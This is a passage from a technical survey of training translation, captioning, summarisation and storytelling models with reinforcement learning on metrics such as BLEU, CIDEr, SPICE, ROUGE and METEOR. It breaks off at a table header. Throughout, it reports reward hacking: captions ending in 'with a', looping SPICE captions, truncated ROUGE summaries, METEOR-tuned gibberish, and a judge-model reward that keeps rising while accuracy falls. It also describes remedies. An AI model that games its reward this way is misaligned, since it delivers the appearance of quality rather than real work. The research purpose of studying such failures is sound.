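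Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found that minimum risk training with smoothed BLEU improved a German–English system on text outside its training domain. The system had been trained on medical text, where its BLEU score hardly changed (58.9 to 58.8). On legal text, computer manuals, subtitles and the Koran, average BLEU rose from 11.2 to 12.0, and the share of hallucinations, fluent translations unrelated to the source, fell from 33% to 26% in a human evaluation. Minimum risk training also made the model more confident in later words, as the peakiness account predicts. But its confidence rose more for correct translations than for random sentences of the same length, which sharpening alone would not explain. They attribute the improvement to the model's exposure to its own output during training, but they had no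 control that separated this from the effect of the BLEU reward.

The same question has returned with large language models that solve mathematics problems. Researchers found that random rewards could improve some of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reproduced this with a narrow set of training prompts, and concluded that random rewards work only if the model is already strongly inclined towards the task. In OLMo, another family of open models, random rewards on a broad set of prompts raised entropy and erased learned behaviour, so an uninformative reward does not always sharpen a model's output distribution. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that when training limits the size of each update, random rewards mainly change entropy. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of one OLMo model were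 trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, but the results differed. The starting model matters a great deal, so it is less surprising that two translation groups obtained different results from a constant reward.

### How much damage BLEU can do to a generator that hardly moves

Reward training changes a translation model slowly, which limits the damage it can do as well as the improvement. A broken sentence with a high score does no harm if the model never samples it. A strong translation model gives almost no probability to incoherent strings of words, and these would rarely score well on BLEU, which compares the output with a reference. The human evaluations are consistent with this. Ratings of GNMT stayed level, and Wang and Sennrich's annotators saw fewer hallucinations, with some loss of fluency. In one of their examples, the likelihood-trained model turned a line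 of the Koran into a warning about driving and using machines. The reward-trained model's output contained a garbled German word but was at least based on the source.

Training such a system on BLEU can encourage only errors that the starting model was already likely to make, such as stopping before an optional last word or choosing the most common phrasing. These look like ordinary translation mistakes, so neither BLEU nor a quick reading will reveal them. A small average drop in quality from such errors could also have gone unnoticed in Google's test of 500 sentences.

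This protection depends on a concentrated starting model, a large vocabulary, few samples and early stopping, not on BLEU itself. Researchers who want larger gains have good reasons to change each of these. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's cross-domain runs, the generator changed by a large amount, with the average probability of its top word rising by about 0.4. This change improved the translations when the reward was BLEU, but made the correct words less likely when the reward was constant.

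## From 2016: captions tuned to CIDEr and SPICE

Image captioning systems gained far more from metric training than translation systems did, and their failures were easier to see. Most of the work uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with at least five human-written captions each. The captions are short, the vocabulary is only about 10,000 words, and a photograph constrains its caption much less than a source sentence constrains its translation. By 2018, some systems had gained more than ten points on the field's main metric but ended nearly half of their captions mid-phrase.

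### How CIDEr scores a caption

BLEU gives as much credit for matching "on a" as for matching "a surfboard". Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, proposed a metric that gives more credit for informative words. It weights each n-gram $k$ in a sentence $s$ by

$$g_k(s)=\frac{\text{count of }k\text{ in }s}{\text{count of all n-grams in }s}\times\log\frac{\text{number of images}}{\text{number of images whose references contain }k}.$$

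The logarithm is close to zero for an n-gram that people use in captions for almost every picture, and large for one they use for only a few. CIDEr then treats the weights of the candidate and of a reference as two vectors and takes the cosine between them, which is 1 if the weights are proportional and 0 if the sentences share no n-grams. The score is the average cosine over all references and over n-grams of one to four words.

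The designers expected people to exploit the metric. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) defines gaming as the case where a sentence that people judge to be poor scores highly, and adopts a hardened version called CIDEr-D. This version limits the credit for repeated n-grams and multiplies each cosine by a length penalty,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\text{candidate length}-\text{reference length})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

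with $\sigma$ set to 6 words by default, a setting that *Is my automatic audio captioning system so bad?* (2022) also uses for descriptions of sounds. CIDEr-D multiplies the result by 10 and papers usually multiply it by another 100, so a score of 100 means an average of only 0.1 before scaling. Most papers that train on "CIDEr" use CIDEr-D.

### Self-critical training

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, introduced the training method that became standard in captioning. It is REINFORCE with a particular baseline. For each photograph, the generator produces one caption by sampling and another greedily, by taking the most probable word at each step. The update is

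$$\big(r(\text{sampled})-r(\text{greedy})\big)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\text{sampled}).$$

Training makes a sampled caption more probable only if it scores higher than the caption the system would currently give a user. The method produces that comparison caption with one more pass through the generator, so it doesn't need a second network to predict rewards.

Rennie and colleagues trained the same network on each of four metrics, including METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms and related word forms.

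| Score | Trained on likelihood | Trained on CIDEr | Trained on BLEU | Trained on ROUGE-L | Trained on METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 90.9 | 106.3 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 80.5 |
| BLEU | 28.6 | 31.9 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 25.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 52.3 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 51.3 |
| METEOR | 24.1 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 25.9 |

Each of the four metrics rose most when it was the reward. Training on METEOR lowered the other three scores, while training on CIDEr raised all four substantially. With larger networks, Rennie and colleagues raised the best CIDEr score on the public COCO server from 104.9 to 114.7, and CIDEr became the usual reward. But agreement among the four metrics is limited evidence of better captions, because they all compare words with the same references and may miss the same faults.

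### Captions that end in "with a"

The supplement to the same paper reports that in early runs, most of the gain in CIDEr came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a" at the ends of captions, despite the clipping and the length penalty.

The effect is simplest to see with BLEU. If the reference is "a man riding a wave on a surfboard", every n-gram in the caption "a man riding a wave" matches, so the caption's score is just the brevity penalty, $e^{1-8/5}=0.549$. Adding "on a" to the end makes the caption ungrammatical but raises its score to $e^{1-8/7}=0.867$, because every n-gram still matches and the caption is closer to the reference in length.

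Rennie and colleagues addressed this by counting the end token as a word in both the references and the generated captions. References end in "wave" or "surfboard" but never in "a", so a caption that breaks off after "a" now contains n-grams that match nothing. With this single reference, BLEU still gives the broken caption a higher score (0.767) than the complete short one (0.482), because an unmatched ending counts no more than any other mismatch. CIDEr penalises the ending much more heavily.

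An invented example with 1,000 photographs shows how. One photograph has the references "a man riding a wave on a surfboard" and "a surfer riding a wave". We count only two-word runs to keep the arithmetic short. "On a" occurs in the references of 500 images, "a man" in 300, "riding a" in 90, "man riding" in 60, "a wave" in 30, "a surfboard" in 25, "wave on" and "a boat" in 20 each, "a surfer" in 15 and "surfer riding" in 10. The end token follows "wave" in the references of 20 images, "surfboard" and "boat" in 15 each, and "a" in none. The standard code gives runs that occur in no references the highest possible weight, as if they had occurred in one image. The table gives the average cosine after the length penalty.

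| Caption | End token ignored | End token counted |
|---|---|---|
| a man riding a wave on a surfboard | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| a man riding a wave on a | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| a man riding a wave | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| a man riding a wave on a boat | 0.51 | 0.39 |

If the metric ignores the end token, the fragment scores almost as well as the correct caption and better than a wrong guess. A generator that can't identify what the man is standing on therefore scores best by stopping after "on a", which gets credit for the common words and avoids choosing a wrong noun. Counting the end token moves the fragment from second place to last.

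Rennie and colleagues report that the change completely solved the problem. They add that the reward must also apply to the end token, because otherwise nothing trains the generator to stop and the captions run on.

### How much of the gain came from fragments

Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, measured how often captions had broken endings in systems that still had the fault. After self-critical training on CIDEr, the rate was 46.4% for a plain network and 43.7% for one with attention, which lets the generator focus on different parts of the photograph for each word. After likelihood training alone, the rate was zero for both. One of the broken captions, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", scored 160.1 on CIDEr.

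When Guo and colleagues cut off the broken endings, the attention network's CIDEr score fell from 105.7 to 100.8. The network had scored 95.1 with likelihood training, so the broken endings accounted for 4.9 of the 10.6 points gained. For the plain network, they accounted for 5.7 of 12.0 points. Roughly half of each network's improvement therefore came from broken endings.

The rise from zero to nearly half is surprising because Choshen and colleagues found in the translation experiments that reward training rarely promotes an initially unlikely word. A likely reason is that the right noun changes from picture to picture, while stopping after "with a" raises the reward for many pictures, so the small updates from different images add up.

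Guo and colleagues kept the reward unchanged and limited which words the generator could choose. In one version, a word is allowed only if the four-word sequence it completes occurs at least five times in the training captions. This cuts the average number of available words from more than 9,000 to 56. It also stops the generator from ending captions with "with a", because people don't end captions that way. In another version, a separate language model trained on the captions excludes words whose probability is below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.005% and doubles with each word, reaching about 2.6% by the tenth.

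| Attention network | CIDEr | Broken endings |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 95.1 | 0% |
| Self-critical training | 105.7 | 43.7% |
| The same, endings cut | 100.8 | 0% |
| Limited to known four-word runs | 102.0 | 0% |
| Limited by a language model | 105.9 | 0% |

The language model eliminated the fragments without lowering the score, probably because it uses the whole caption so far and so excludes fewer good words. On the public server, however, it scored 104.3, while the unrestricted network scored 109.3 even though 72.7% of its captions there broke off mid-sentence.

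Volunteers then compared captions for 200 images in 1,000 judgments. They preferred the four-word-run version 400 times and the unrestricted one 251 times, and rated them about the same 349 times. The unrestricted captions still had their broken endings, so we can't tell whether the restricted generator describes photographs better or only finishes its sentences. The restricted system also learned from the best of ten samples per image, while the unrestricted one did not.

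### An implementation detail that decides rankings

Counting the end token is a simpler remedy, and it worked in video captioning too. Phan, Henter and colleagues (2017), in *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning*, first got captions such as "a woman is talking to a". They report that adding the end token to the references when computing the reward "substantially prevents" incomplete sentences. Rennie and colleagues made a stronger claim, but neither group gives the rate of broken endings before and after the change.

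The remedy did not prevent an ordinary trade-off between metrics. Phan and colleagues first weighted the likelihood loss of each human-written caption by that caption's own CIDEr score, so that typical captions counted more than unusual ones. This step, which used no generated text, raised CIDEr from 47.3 to 49.7 and BLEU from 43.0 to 44.1. Reinforcement learning then raised CIDEr to as much as 54.2 but lowered BLEU to 41.4, below its starting value.

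Many later systems left the end token out anyway. In *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023) trained four starting models, differing only in random seed, both with and without the end token in the reward. On test photographs, the average CIDEr score was 128.9 with it and 130.9 without it, but 49.6% of the captions from the models trained without it had broken endings. About nine in ten of those ended in "a". When Hu and colleagues removed the fragments, the score without the end token fell to 127.3. Omitting the token therefore raised the published score but made the underlying captions slightly worse, even as measured by CIDEr.

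The 49.6% is close to the rates Guo and colleagues found. They do not say whether the reward counted the end token, but omitting it would explain their results.

The remedy deters fragments through longer n-grams such as "a" plus the end token, as in the worked example. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that fragments appear unless programmers include the end token both in the captions that the metric compares and in the reference counts from which it computes the weights. Hu and colleagues attribute the remedy to the end token having a higher weight than function words like "a", but the end token alone has a weight of zero, since it occurs in the references of every image and $\log 1=0$.

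Hu and colleagues retrained three published systems and found that leaving out the end token raised CIDEr by 1.6 to 3.4 points on test images and by up to 4.1 on validation images. AoANet, a leading system of 2019, rose from 127.6 to 131.0, close to the 131.8 that X-Transformer, a leading system of 2020, scored with the end token included. They then looked for the code behind 25 published systems. Twelve included the end token, eight left it out, and they could not find the code for the other five. Readers can't tell from a paper's sample captions whether a system left out the token, because about half the captions of an affected system look fine. Hu and colleagues therefore wrote a small program that generates a standard label for a system's settings, which researchers can publish with their scores.

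CIDEr-D has a different fault with longer captions. *CIDEr-R* (2021) observes that CIDEr-D's length penalty teaches a generator to match the length of the references by repeating words. The penalty depends on the difference in word count, regardless of how long the reference is. A 20-word caption for a 40-word reference keeps only 0.4% of its score. *CIDEr-R* replaces the constant $2\sigma^2$ in the length penalty with the square of the reference length, which would let the same caption keep 78%, and adds a separate penalty for repetition.

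### SPICE, and why its captions loop

SPICE, a metric from 2016, compares graphs rather than n-grams. It parses the references into a graph of objects, their attributes and the relations between them, such as a truck, its red colour and its position on a street. It then parses the caption the same way and measures how well the two graphs agree. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) noted in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* that SPICE was the only existing metric to correlate strongly with human ratings, and that it ranked human captions above those of the systems entered in the COCO competition. The older metrics ranked the best systems' captions above the human ones.

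Training on SPICE alone produced long, repetitive captions, even though it had looked like an ideal reward. One caption for a photograph of a fire engine includes "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus". Liu and colleagues explain that syntax doesn't affect the SPICE score as long as a parser can process the sentence. The way SPICE compares graphs probably encourages repetition too. Repeating a fact doesn't add it to the graph twice, so it doesn't lower the score, and every extra phrase is another chance to match a relation in the references.

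They concluded from this that a metric should give high scores to captions that people consider good, and only to those. SPICE meets the first requirement but not the second. Metrics are usually validated by comparing their rankings of existing captions with human ratings. This can easily miss the problem, because nobody had yet written looping captions to include in the comparison.

Their solution was SPIDEr, the sum of SPICE and CIDEr with equal weights. CIDEr penalises the loops, and SPICE rewards getting the objects and relations right. They also changed the training method to reduce noise. They completed each partial caption several times at random and gave its latest word the average score of the completions, instead of giving every word the score of the finished caption.

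A system trained on a weighted mix of BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr scored higher than one trained on SPIDEr on all seven of the server's measures, including CIDEr (101.3 against 100.0). Human raters nevertheless preferred the SPIDEr system. Three people rated each caption for 492 photographs as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the share of captions rated okay or better was four percentage points higher for SPIDEr ($p=0.014$).

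Both systems also did significantly better than likelihood training, for which only 38% of captions were rated better than bad. So training on even the older metrics improved captions for readers, as training on BLEU had improved Shen and colleagues' Chinese–English translations. Human-written captions did far better, at 87%.

### Vocabulary, variety and detail

CIDEr favours safe captions because it rewards content that the references agree on. If one of five people mentions a blue sign, a caption that includes the sign scores higher against that person's reference and slightly lower against the other four. Phan and colleagues wanted this effect because it stops odd or mistaken human captions from distorting training. However, it also teaches the generator to write what most people would write about most similar pictures.

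Guo and colleagues found some evidence of the narrowing by counting captions that don't appear word for word in the training data. These made up 59% of captions from unrestricted self-critical training and 78% from the version limited to known four-word sequences. This is odd, since limiting word choice increased novelty. The true gap may be wider because broken captions, which nobody writes, count as novel. Many of the unrestricted system's complete captions must therefore have been copies of training captions.

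Rennie and colleagues' examples also show the sharpening seen in translation. For a photograph of a seabird, their likelihood-trained and reward-trained systems both ranked "a white bird flying over a body of water" first. But reward training raised the average probability per word from about 63% to 98%, so random samples from the reward-trained system would hardly vary.

Captions can lose variety without losing content. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, asked people to list the objects, backgrounds and relations in 1,000 images, then measured what share of the listed words appeared in the captions. Training on CIDEr raised this share from 13.0% to 23.1% for objects, and by smaller amounts for backgrounds and relations. But the captions were no better at distinguishing one photograph from another. A search program given a caption ranked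 the right photograph first 20.9% of the time after CIDEr training and 21.8% after likelihood training.

### A reward that looks at the picture

Cho and colleagues wanted more distinctive captions, so they replaced the reference captions in the reward with a score from CLIP, a network trained on image–text pairs from the web. The score measures how well a text fits an image, but CLIP had not learned to judge grammar. One caption from a model trained on this score describes planes outside an airport window and then ends with "window motion position area motionn".

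| Reward | CIDEr | CLIP score | Right photograph ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood) | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIP | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CLIP and CIDEr | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% |
| CLIP and grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

CIDEr fell from 110.3 to 11.2, partly because of the stray words and partly because the captions included correct details that the references lack. The search program was a version of CLIP, so a caption that exploited quirks of CLIP would also do well on the search test. The captions' advantage over human captions, which led to the right photograph only 29.5% of the time, is therefore weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

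Cho and colleagues tried to repair the grammar by training an addition to CLIP to tell human captions from copies damaged by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping and shuffling words. They then added its score to the reward. CIDEr recovered to 71.0 and the repetition mostly disappeared from their examples, while the captions stayed more distinctive than those from a model trained on CIDEr. The grammar check is limited to the kinds of damage that its designers thought of.

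Human annotators preferred the repaired captions to CIDEr-trained ones in 51% of comparisons and preferred the CIDEr-trained ones in 31%, with ties in the rest. They preferred the repaired captions to likelihood-trained ones by a narrower margin, 49% to 42%. The annotators may therefore have liked the CIDEr-trained captions less than the likelihood-trained ones, whereas Liu and colleagues' raters found the opposite for their metric-trained systems. But each comparison used only 50 images, and nobody compared the CIDEr-trained captions directly with the likelihood-trained ones.

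### Longer captions since 2025

Recent captioning research aims for detailed descriptions, for which the short COCO references are little help. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) argue in *The Devil is in the EOS* that modern captioners can already write such descriptions but have learned from COCO to stop early. Their training method uses no metric. After the generator writes a caption, the update lowers the probability of the end token at the point where the caption stopped.

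In one of their three models, average caption length on a set of detailed photographs rose from 10 to 39 words, and a score for correctly named objects, attributes and relations rose from 34.6 to 46.5. The extra detail often appeared in the middle of the caption, not just at the end. Forbidding the end token while the original model wrote its captions worked much worse, because the model strung several short captions together. The detail score still rose to 40.9, while a language model's rating of coherence fell from 3.0 to 2.2 out of 5, so this score, like SPICE, would be a risky reward on its own.

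The method has no natural stopping point, since the loss keeps falling until the generator never ends a caption. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva stopped training when captions reached 60 tokens, the most that fitted in their graphics card's memory. Longer training produced more repetition and more invented objects. Even at 60 tokens, the share of mentioned objects absent from the COCO references had risen from 2.4% to 7.3%, though some of those objects may have been in the pictures.

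They also found that CIDEr was useless for detailed captions, giving almost every system a score of zero on references averaging 136 words. They attribute this to the many n-grams in long references, but if they used CIDEr-D, the length penalty alone would explain the zeros, because a difference of 100 words between caption and reference multiplies the score by about $10^{-60}$.

Other recent systems have a judge model answer questions about the image from the caption alone, and reward the caption when the answers are correct. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with this reward alone, the accuracy of the captions drops markedly late in training while the reward keeps rising. The questions check only for missing facts, so the reward does not penalise invented details that no question covers.

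Tang and colleagues added a second reward for accuracy, so that a caption loses reward for false statements as well as for omissions. They split the caption into separate claims and use the judge model to check whether each one is true of the image. In automated contests against captions from three other models, their two-billion-parameter model scored 46.4, up from 41.4 before this training. The judge in those contests was a larger model from the same Qwen3-VL family as the captioner, and was also used to help write the training questions, so a test with human readers would be more convincing.

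## From 2017: summaries tuned to ROUGE and stories tuned to METEOR

A news summary runs to several sentences, and two good summaries of the same article may share few words. Stories that people write about the same set of photographs differ even more. Training on metrics damaged these longer texts more than captions, and in one case produced stories made up almost entirely of words like "the" and "of". Researchers responded either by keeping a likelihood term in the training loss or by replacing the fixed metric with a reward learned from human writing.

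### ROUGE and METEOR

ROUGE is a family of metrics from 2004 that compare a summary with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $\ell$ words, the summary $n$ and the reference $m$, then precision is $\ell/n$ and recall is $\ell/m$. Papers usually report the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

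$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2\ell}{n+m}.$$

METEOR came out of dissatisfaction with BLEU, which has no direct measure of recall. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, compared metrics with human ratings of seven Chinese–English translation systems. Recall of single words correlated with the ratings at 0.94, BLEU at 0.82 and precision at 0.75. Their metric therefore pairs off the words of the two texts, accepting shared stems and synonyms as matches, and gives recall $R$ nine times the weight of precision $P$:

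$$\text{METEOR}=\frac{10PR}{R+9P}\left(1-0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^{3}\right).$$

A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent in both texts. The term in brackets lowers the score by at most half when the matches are scattered.

| Candidate (reference: the ferry leaves at nine tonight) | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| A: the ferry leaves at nine | 0.91 | 0.84 |
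| B: the ferry departs at nine tonight | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| C: the ferry was late | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Unlike BLEU, GLEU and ROUGE-L, METEOR puts the accurate paraphrase first, provided its dictionary lists "departs" as a synonym of "leaves".

But because METEOR weights recall more heavily than precision, padding can raise a text's score. Suppose a reference has 40 words. A 20-word candidate matches 16 of them in runs of four, and a 60-word candidate matches 24 in runs of two. With equal weights on precision and recall and no penalty for scattered matches, the short text would score 0.53 and the long one 0.48. Under METEOR, the short text scores 0.42 and the long one 0.54.

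### The best-scoring summaries were the least readable

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, applied self-critical training to news summaries, with ROUGE-L as the reward. Their main dataset consists of CNN and Daily Mail articles, averaging 632 tokens after truncation, with summaries averaging 53. They started from a likelihood-trained network and continued training it either on the reward alone or on a mixture of both losses,

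$$L=\gamma\,L_{\text{reward}}+(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{likelihood}},\qquad\gamma=0.9984.$$

They then showed raters 100 articles with the summaries from each system, without revealing which system had produced which. Five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
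|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the worst readability. Paulus and colleagues print an example about a Formula 1 race, in which the reward-only summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for likelihood training and 44.00 for the mixture. The reward-only summary opens with two good sentences and ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." They report that the most common fault in the reward-only summaries was short, truncated sentences towards the end.

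The formula for ROUGE-L suggests why stray words can raise the score. Adding one word raises $n$ by 1, and also raises $\ell$ by 1 if the word extends the match. The expected score therefore rises whenever the chance of a match exceeds $\ell/(n+m)$, which is half the current score. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, adding a word with a one-in-five chance of matching raises the expected score, whether or not the word belongs to a sentence. Common words such as "in" and "and" can often be that likely to match.

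Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, which produced summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly. The same arithmetic applies to word pairs, and ROUGE-2 has a further weakness because a pair can match anywhere in the reference. With ROUGE-L, writing more usually adds little to the score once the match has reached the end of the reference.

In their abstract, Paulus and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and add that human raters found "our model" produced better summaries, but these results come from two different models. The model that scored 41.16 produced the least readable summaries. The raters gave the good ratings to the mixed model, which had a ROUGE-1 score of 39.87.

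### How a likelihood term protects fluency

ROUGE gives nearly the same score to many good and bad ways of continuing a summary. If a sampled summary and the greedy one score the same, the reward loss has no gradient, even when one of them is full of fragments. The likelihood loss has a gradient at every token of every reference, where it raises the probability of the word the human writer used and lowers that of every other word in proportion to its current probability. So as reward training makes a fragment more likely, the likelihood loss lowers its probability more strongly.

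A simplified choice shows how strong this protection is. Suppose that at some point the generator either completes a sentence, with probability $p$, or writes a fragment that earns $d$ more reward, where ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1. Human writers always complete the sentence. Leaving out constants, training then maximises

$$(1-\gamma)\log p-\gamma\,d\,p,$$

and the best value is $p=(1-\gamma)/(\gamma d)$, or 1 if that ratio is larger than 1. With $\gamma=0.9984$ the generator should always complete the sentence as long as the fragment earns no more than about 0.0016 extra. Take a 53-word summary with a 53-word reference and 20 words in common. Adding a stray word that has a one-in-four chance of matching raises the expected ROUGE-L by about 0.0011, so the likelihood term wins. If a fragment earned 0.01 extra, the generator would complete the sentence only 16% of the time. In a real network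 the same weights serve every position, so these figures are only a rough guide. They do show that the term protects fluency where the reward for bad writing is small, and gives way where it is large.

The likelihood term matters despite its weight of 0.0016 because the two losses differ in scale. Self-critical training multiplies the log-probability of the sampled summary by the difference between two ROUGE scores, while the log-probability of the reference counts in full. If that difference is 0.02, the sampled summary has an effective weight of 0.02 and the reference 0.0016, a ratio of about 12 to 1 rather than the 624 to 1 that the nominal weights suggest. The reward difference is also positive for some samples and negative for others, so its effects partly cancel, while the likelihood term always moves the model towards human text. Google's weight of 0.017 in GNMT looked negligible for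 much the same reason.

Losses that mix reward with likelihood soon became common in summarisation. *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory* (2018), for example, adopted one because Paulus and colleagues had shown that training on reward alone produced summaries that scored well but were not fluent. Adding a likelihood term later also fixed training on BLEURT, a neural metric.

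### What the likelihood term costs

On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the mixture raised ROUGE-L by 1.4 points, compared with 3.6 for reward-only training. The difference was much smaller on a set of New York Times articles, where the mixture gained 2.7 points and reward-only training gained 2.9, but nobody rated those summaries for readability. The mixture's lower scores matter little if the missing points came from fragments.

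The term doesn't make summaries true either. In the Formula 1 example, the mixed summary is mostly grammatical, but it describes the driver Jenson Button as somebody's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". According to the article, Nico Rosberg had beaten his team-mate Lewis Hamilton only once in 11 races. The likelihood-trained summary also contains an invented fact, so the reward didn't necessarily cause this error.

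Some of the mixed system's fluency may also have come from a rule that Paulus and colleagues applied when generating the final summaries, which blocked any three-word sequence that had already appeared. Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, trained their own network with the same mixed loss but left the rule out. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, 67% of the five-word sequences in its summaries were repeats. They don't give the rate for likelihood training alone, so the reward may not have caused all of the repetition.

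Li and colleagues concluded that the likelihood term is unnecessary with a better reward. They used BERTScore, which compares BERT's representations of words in context, so a synonym can score nearly as high as an exact match. With this reward alone, repeats fell to 22%. Human judges found these summaries more fluent than those from the ROUGE mixture in 54% of comparisons and less fluent in 32%. Adding a likelihood term to BERTScore hardly changed the result, at 56% and 29%. This is decent evidence that the need for the term depends on the reward, although the rule against repetition would probably have narrowed the gap.

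The likelihood term also needs a human-written summary for every article. ROUGE already needs one, so this is a drawback only with rewards that don't, such as the one in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019). Their program hides a name in a sentence of the article and measures how confidently a question-answering network can recover it from the summary. On human ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected, this confidence score had a correlation of 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L.

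Scialom and colleagues trained one network with ROUGE-L as the reward and another with a combination of ROUGE-L and two question-answering scores, weighted to fit those human ratings. Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 articles. The ROUGE reward raised ROUGE-1 from 42.24 to 45.62 but lowered readability from 7.07 to 2.14, an even steeper fall than in the original experiment. The combined reward left readability almost unchanged at 6.96 and raised relevance from 5.82 to 6.21.

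When they replaced half of the training data with articles that had no reference summaries, relevance rose further, to between 6.26 and 6.80 depending on where the articles came from. Readability was slightly lower in all three cases, at 6.40 to 6.89. The lack of a likelihood term for those articles could explain this, but their reward also lacked ROUGE, so the cause isn't certain.

Scialom and colleagues say that all their reward runs used a mixed loss, which makes the collapse in readability under ROUGE worrying. They don't clearly state the weight for that run. For the question-answering rewards they set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which gives the likelihood loss about 300 times the weight that Paulus and colleagues gave it. Scialom and colleagues take this value as a sign that a better reward needs less help from likelihood, but their best system relied on likelihood more heavily than Paulus and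 colleagues' did, unless their reward was on a much larger scale.

Exposure bias also limits the protection a mixed loss gives, because the loss makes a first mistake less likely but doesn't teach the generator to recover from it. Human summaries rarely contain fragments or repeated phrases, so the likelihood loss gives the generator little practice in continuing after either. This is consistent with what Scialom and colleagues observed: summaries from the ROUGE-trained network often began sensibly and then drifted into meaningless text.

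### Stories that score well on METEOR

In visual storytelling, a program writes a short story about five photographs from an album, usually one sentence per photograph. Every album has five human-written stories as references. In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) took a network already trained by likelihood and trained it further on each of four metrics separately.

| Reward | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
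|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood) | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| METEOR | 68.1 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| BLEU | 62.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| CIDEr | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

Training on METEOR raised the average METEOR score to 40.2. One of the stories included in that average begins "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and continues "They were to be a of the." The network trained on ROUGE-L repeated "we the was a . and to the ." five times.

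The scores fit the way each metric works. With METEOR as the reward, BLEU-1, which counts single words, rose by almost six points, while BLEU-4 fell by half. The generator had learned which words would match but not how to put them together. Phrases like "a lot of the" and "to be" occur in stories about almost anything, so they add to recall whatever the photographs show, and METEOR subtracts at most half of the score for poor order. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes a later version of the metric that gives function words such as "of" and "the" a third of the weight of content words. This weakens the incentive to use such phrases but doesn't remove it, because function words are much easier to guess. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matches, so a string of function words in a common order can score well even if it contains no phrase that a person would write.

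BLEU and CIDEr had the opposite fault, in that many coherent stories scored close to zero on them. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a simple, repetitive but sensible story about a restaurant meal ("The food was delicious") scored zero on BLEU-3 because it shared no run of three words with its reference. With so many scores near zero, the policy gradient provided little training signal. Training on BLEU barely changed any of the scores, and training on CIDEr lowered CIDEr from 8.7 to 8.1.

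CIDEr had worked well as a reward for captions because five people describing the same photograph tend to mention the same things. There is little agreement for it to measure when five people make up stories about an album. CIDEr training also made the stories less likely to pass as human, a decline that doesn't show up in any metric in the table. When people saw a machine's story beside a human one and had to say which was human, they chose the machine's in 22.4% of cases after likelihood training and 13.8% after CIDEr training.

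### A reward learned from human stories

Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second network to supply the reward. It takes a sentence and its photograph and returns a score. They trained the two networks in turn, holding one fixed while the other learned. The reward network learned to score human stories above the generator's, and the generator learned by policy gradient to write stories that scored higher.

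A fixed metric keeps the same flaws throughout training. If a phrase like "of the. They were" earns a high reward from the learned network, the generator starts to fill its samples with such phrases, and the next round of training lowers their reward. The method is adversarial because the two networks train against each other.

The generator's objective also differs from plain expected reward. For a story $y$, the update uses

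$$r(y)-\log p_\theta(y)$$

minus a baseline, so an improbable story earns a bonus. With $r$ held fixed, the best generator writes each story with a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. A story that scores one point more than another should appear about 2.7 times as often, whereas under plain expected reward the top-scoring story would take all the probability.

Raters judged 150 stories from each system, with five people per story.

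| Training | Machine's story taken for the human one | Human story identified | Unsure |
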